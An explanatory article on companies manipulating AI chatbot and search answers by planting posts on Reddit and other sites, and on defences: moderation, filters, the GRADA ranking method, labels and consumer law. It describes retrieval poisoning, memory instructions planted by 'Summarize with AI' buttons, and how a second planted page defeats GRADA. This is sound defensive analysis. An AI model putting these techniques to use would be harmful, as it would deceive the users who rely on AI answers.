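Some Reddit communities have restricted posts or warned their members. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that moderators of r/biohackers, a community about supplements and experimental drugs, found companies selling peptides and hormone therapy posting there to influence chatbots. In late May 2026 the moderators banned new standalone posts on both subjects. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) stresses that they objected to the manipulation, not to the subjects. A community for software businesses banned promotional posts in June, according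 to EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?*. The moderators of r/jewelry told members to look out for disguised marketing after a jeweller advertised for a "Reddit strategy manager".

Moderation probably makes gaming more expensive. EMARKETER reports that one agency charges at least $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 mentions of a brand on Reddit, or at least $25 each, while the Fudan team paid about $1 per post on other sites. Getting past moderators may account for part of the difference, though the services also differ in other ways.

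These bans also restrict honest members, since someone with a real question about hormone therapy can no longer start a discussion of it on r/biohackers. A narrower rule would be hard to apply because fake posts increasingly resemble normal conversation, as TechSpot's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* reports.

An AI company can also give a whole platform less weight. OpenAI may have done this to Reddit in August, when ChatGPT almost stopped citing it, though a fault in the data could also explain the fall, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). If OpenAI did this deliberately, useful posts lost visibility along with the spam.

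### Screening out planted text

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech inserted invented recommendations into search results, then tested several defences. The simplest was to block eight sites with user-generated content, including Reddit, which stops the attack because the altered pages never reach the agent. The average report then drew on 10.2 web pages instead of 12.5, and another language model rated its quality 4.26 out of 5, down from 4.30.

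The paper says that blocking degrades the reports, but the score fell by only 0.04 points, which is very small. Zhang and colleagues argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and may miss the loss of first-hand experience. This is plausible, since a report on cancelling a broadband contract could be worse without advice from people who have done it, but the experiment doesn't show how much worse. Blocking also does nothing about planted text on sites outside the list.

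They next tried to detect the planted recommendations. Some attacks on AI systems use near-gibberish, which stands out because language models assign it a low probability. The planted recommendations were more fluent than ordinary posts, so a filter that removed improbable text would delete real people's comments and keep the planted ones. Reversing the filter would barely help. The best of three detectors scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

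Another option is to have a language model check each passage for signs of manipulation. Checking only user-generated pages would increase the number of model calls by 7–11%, while checking every page would increase it by 33–61%. The smaller increase seems acceptable for a long report, but Zhang and colleagues measured only the extra calls, not how many planted passages a model would catch. They warn that false alarms would remove honest comments that happen to mention a brand.

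Checking the finished report didn't work either, because the attack changed only a sentence or two. Reports with an invented recommendation closely resembled clean reports on the same question. In practice, a company wouldn't have a clean report to compare with.

### Comparing pages with one another

In *GRADA*, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) propose a defence based on agreement among the retrieved documents. They observed that a planted document usually resembles the query closely, because its writer wants the system to find it, but resembles the genuine documents less.

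Their system fetches ten documents instead of five and connects each pair with a weight:

weight(i, j) = similarity(i, j) − α × [similarity(i, query) + similarity(j, query)]

If the result is negative, the weight is zero. The constant α sets the penalty for resembling the query. The system then scores the documents with a version of PageRank, in which each document passes its score to the others in proportion to these weights. It gives the five highest-scoring documents to the model.

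Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.3 and that three honest pages have a similarity of 0.6 to one another and 0.5 to the query. The weight between any two of them is 0.6 − 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.3. A planted page has a similarity of 0.9 to the query and 0.4 to each honest page. Its weight with each of them is 0.4 − 0.3 × (0.9 + 0.5) = −0.02, which becomes zero. With the usual damping factor of 0.85, each honest page scores 0.25 and the planted page scores 0.15/4 = 0.0375.

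In the experiments, GRADA worked well against a single planted document. With GPT-3.5 and questions people had typed into Google, attacks that planted an instruction succeeded 98% of the time without a defence and 2% with one version of GRADA. The success rate of attacks that planted a false answer fell from 55.7% to 3% with the version that penalises similarity to the query. The paper's summary gives the reduction as up to 80%, though some individual results are larger. Versions without the penalty reduced false answers by only about 10% on questions that require facts from several documents.

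The method works only if most of the documents are genuine. Zheng and colleagues planted only one document per question because they reasoned that a system could detect and merge near-identical ones. But if the attacker in the example adds a second page that supports the first, the two pass their scores to each other, as pages in a link farm do, and all five pages score 0.2. The scores stay the same even if the attacker rewords the planted pages until they are no more alike than the honest ones, because the weight between them would still be above zero.

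GRADA could also hurt honest publishers. A garden centre might publish a trial that contradicts the usual advice on clover. Because its page differs from the others, GRADA may treat it much like a planted one if it also answers the question directly. Penalising such pages would conflict with Google's advice to offer a unique point of view.

When there are no independent pages to compare, an AI system can at least warn the user. In the Abu Dhabi experiment, only about a quarter of the answers that used a planted page gave a warning. Ray found that an AI Overview about search optimisation experts described the industry as "saturated with self-proclaimed experts". A warning such as "the only sources are pages by the manufacturer" would harm an honest new company less than exclusion, and would give it a reason to have its product tested independently. The system would have to count independent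 authors, though, because the manufacturer might have paid for some of the other pages.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Keeping ranking signals secret helps most when they are easy to fake. If Google announced that a recent date raised a page's rank, publishers would change their dates. But some publishers would pay for product trials by independent laboratories if Google announced that it rewarded them. So a search company has little reason to hide signals that are hard to fake, and may benefit from publicising them.

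Unfortunately, the signals that take little effort to add to a page are the easiest to discover by trial and error. AI answers vary randomly, which slows this down. A publisher would need about 680 answers for each version of its page to detect, with reasonable confidence, an increase in citations from 10% to 15% of answers. It could collect that many by having a program, rather than a person, ask the question repeatedly.

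Secrecy can hurt honest publishers. Google notifies them of manual actions, but a drop in traffic caused by an automatic system can look like an ordinary fluctuation, and recovery can take months. An owner who doesn't know the cause may remove useful pages or pay a consultant to guess at it.

*Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues for more outside scrutiny. It raises three concerns about GEO. The first is concentrated influence. An AI system passes only a few pages to the model, so a slight change in scores can push a page over the cut-off and change what many people read. The second is undisclosed commercial influence. The third is that academic research overlooks much of what the industry does, such as writing for many versions of a question, posting on outside platforms and watching the results on live systems. The live tests of 2026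 have begun to fill this gap.

To reduce concentration, the paper proposes a "Why this answer" panel and a button that shows alternative evidence. It also recommends that regulators require a general description of which sources are eligible and how the system filters them. The paper argues that citations alone don't let readers fully challenge an answer, because they show only the pages that passed the filter and readers can't ask why others failed.

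The paper also recommends that auditors put a fixed set of questions to AI systems every day for two weeks and then weekly, recording which sources appear and how long they keep appearing. But Google's spam policies prohibit automated queries without its permission. This rule makes it harder for spammers to discover the signals and for researchers to check Google's claims. Supervised access for auditors would avoid most of this conflict, and the paper suggests something similar.

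### Making honest evidence pay

Even some of the features that Google recommends are easy to fake. In its guide, Google encourages first-hand reviews, but a language model can invent a convincing account of using a weedkiller.

Reputation is harder to fake, but it favours established companies. Small publishers can also provide a verifiable record of a page's *provenance*, meaning who published it and when. This record identifies someone who can be held responsible if the page is false, though it doesn't show that the page is true. Being identifiable increases L in the penalty formula. If a false claim would cost an identifiable publisher $9,000 in traffic, checking a random tenth of its claims would make the $14 trick unprofitable, but no amount of checking would deter an anonymous publisher with nothing to lose.

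The garden centre could support its weedkiller trials with dated photographs, raw measurements and the address of the test lawn. A dishonest competitor could invent all of these, but each detail would give a checker another chance to catch the lie. But if search companies required this documentation from everyone, they would exclude experienced gardeners who know the answer but have no records to show for it.

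Someone also has to pay for the trials. AI companies could pay publishers to make up for the visits they lose, but paying per citation would also increase the reward for gaming the system. Suppose the gardening magazine that lost 2,000 visits a month had earned 2 cents from each, or $40 a month. If AI answers cite it 2,000 times a month, 2 cents per citation would cover the loss. But a site that generated its pages for almost nothing would be paid at the same rate.

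Licences with named publishers avoid much of this problem, but they favour publishers large enough to negotiate and don't necessarily pay the people who do the work. Reddit, for example, licenses posts written by its members to Google for training. A fund that paid for independent tests directly, whether or not anyone cited them, would give publishers the least reason to chase citations, but it would need a good way to choose the testers.

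### Labels and consumer law

*Position* proposes that AI systems label an answer when its sources have a material commercial connection. The label would depend on clear signs such as affiliate links or the tags that publishers add to sponsored links. The paper acknowledges that unreliable labels could reduce trust in accurate information, so it recommends missing some cases rather than labeling pages wrongly.

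Many of these signs depend on publishers voluntarily disclosing their interests. The label appears on reviewers who tag sponsored links but not on those who hide the payment, which puts honest reviewers at a disadvantage. It works better for affiliate links, because the link usually has to carry a code for the reviewer to get paid. The paper also proposes that AI companies demote sources that hide commercial influence, which would restore the incentive to disclose if the companies could detect the hidden influence.

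Consumer law already prohibits most disguised advertising. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires clear labels on paid promotion and has had a rule against fake consumer reviews since 2024. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans unlabelled paid articles, traders posing as consumers, and search results that conceal payment for a higher rank. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has similar bans on disguised advertising and fake reviews, and allows the regulator to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

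A manufacturer that pays for a forum post by an invented dog owner would therefore probably break the law in all three places, whatever a chatbot did with the post. An AI company that took money to recommend a product without saying so would run a similar risk. If a model summarises a properly labelled advert and drops the label, it is unclear whether the advertiser or the AI company has to tell the reader, because the advertiser disclosed the payment and the AI company received none of it. *Position* recommends that policymakers extend the FTC's disclosure rules to AI answers, which could settle the question.

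Time's adverts for AI companies' bots raise this problem and may also break Google's spam policies. These prohibit *cloaking*, which means showing search engines and people different content to manipulate rankings and mislead users. The adverts could fall under this rule if Google's crawler receives them, but the outcome would depend on how Google judged the magazine's intent. The rule wouldn't stop Time from serving the adverts to other companies' bots.

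Legal action works best against companies with a name, an address and assets. It does little against an anonymous seller of forum posts in another country, although regulators can still pursue the brand that paid for the posts.

### What a reader can do

A reader who wants to know whether a new weedkiller is safe for dogs should look for a source that the manufacturer couldn't have written or paid for, such as a regulator or a veterinary school. The reader can also open the cited pages to see whether they all repeat the same company trial.

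In the Abu Dhabi study, asking sceptically helped only a little, and using a planted page's own vocabulary made that page more likely to appear. Users may therefore do better to avoid the seller's terms. For example, a new brand of weedkiller often contains an old active ingredient, and searching for the ingredient can turn up years of independent research when searching for the brand may find only the manufacturer's material.

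People who have clicked "Summarize with AI" buttons should check their assistant's saved memories and delete any instruction to trust a particular company.

The quickest way to check a "best of" list is to see whether its publisher sells the top-ranked product. If only the manufacturer has written about a weedkiller, rewording the question won't turn up independent evidence, and a dog owner would do better to phone a vet or keep the dog off the lawn.
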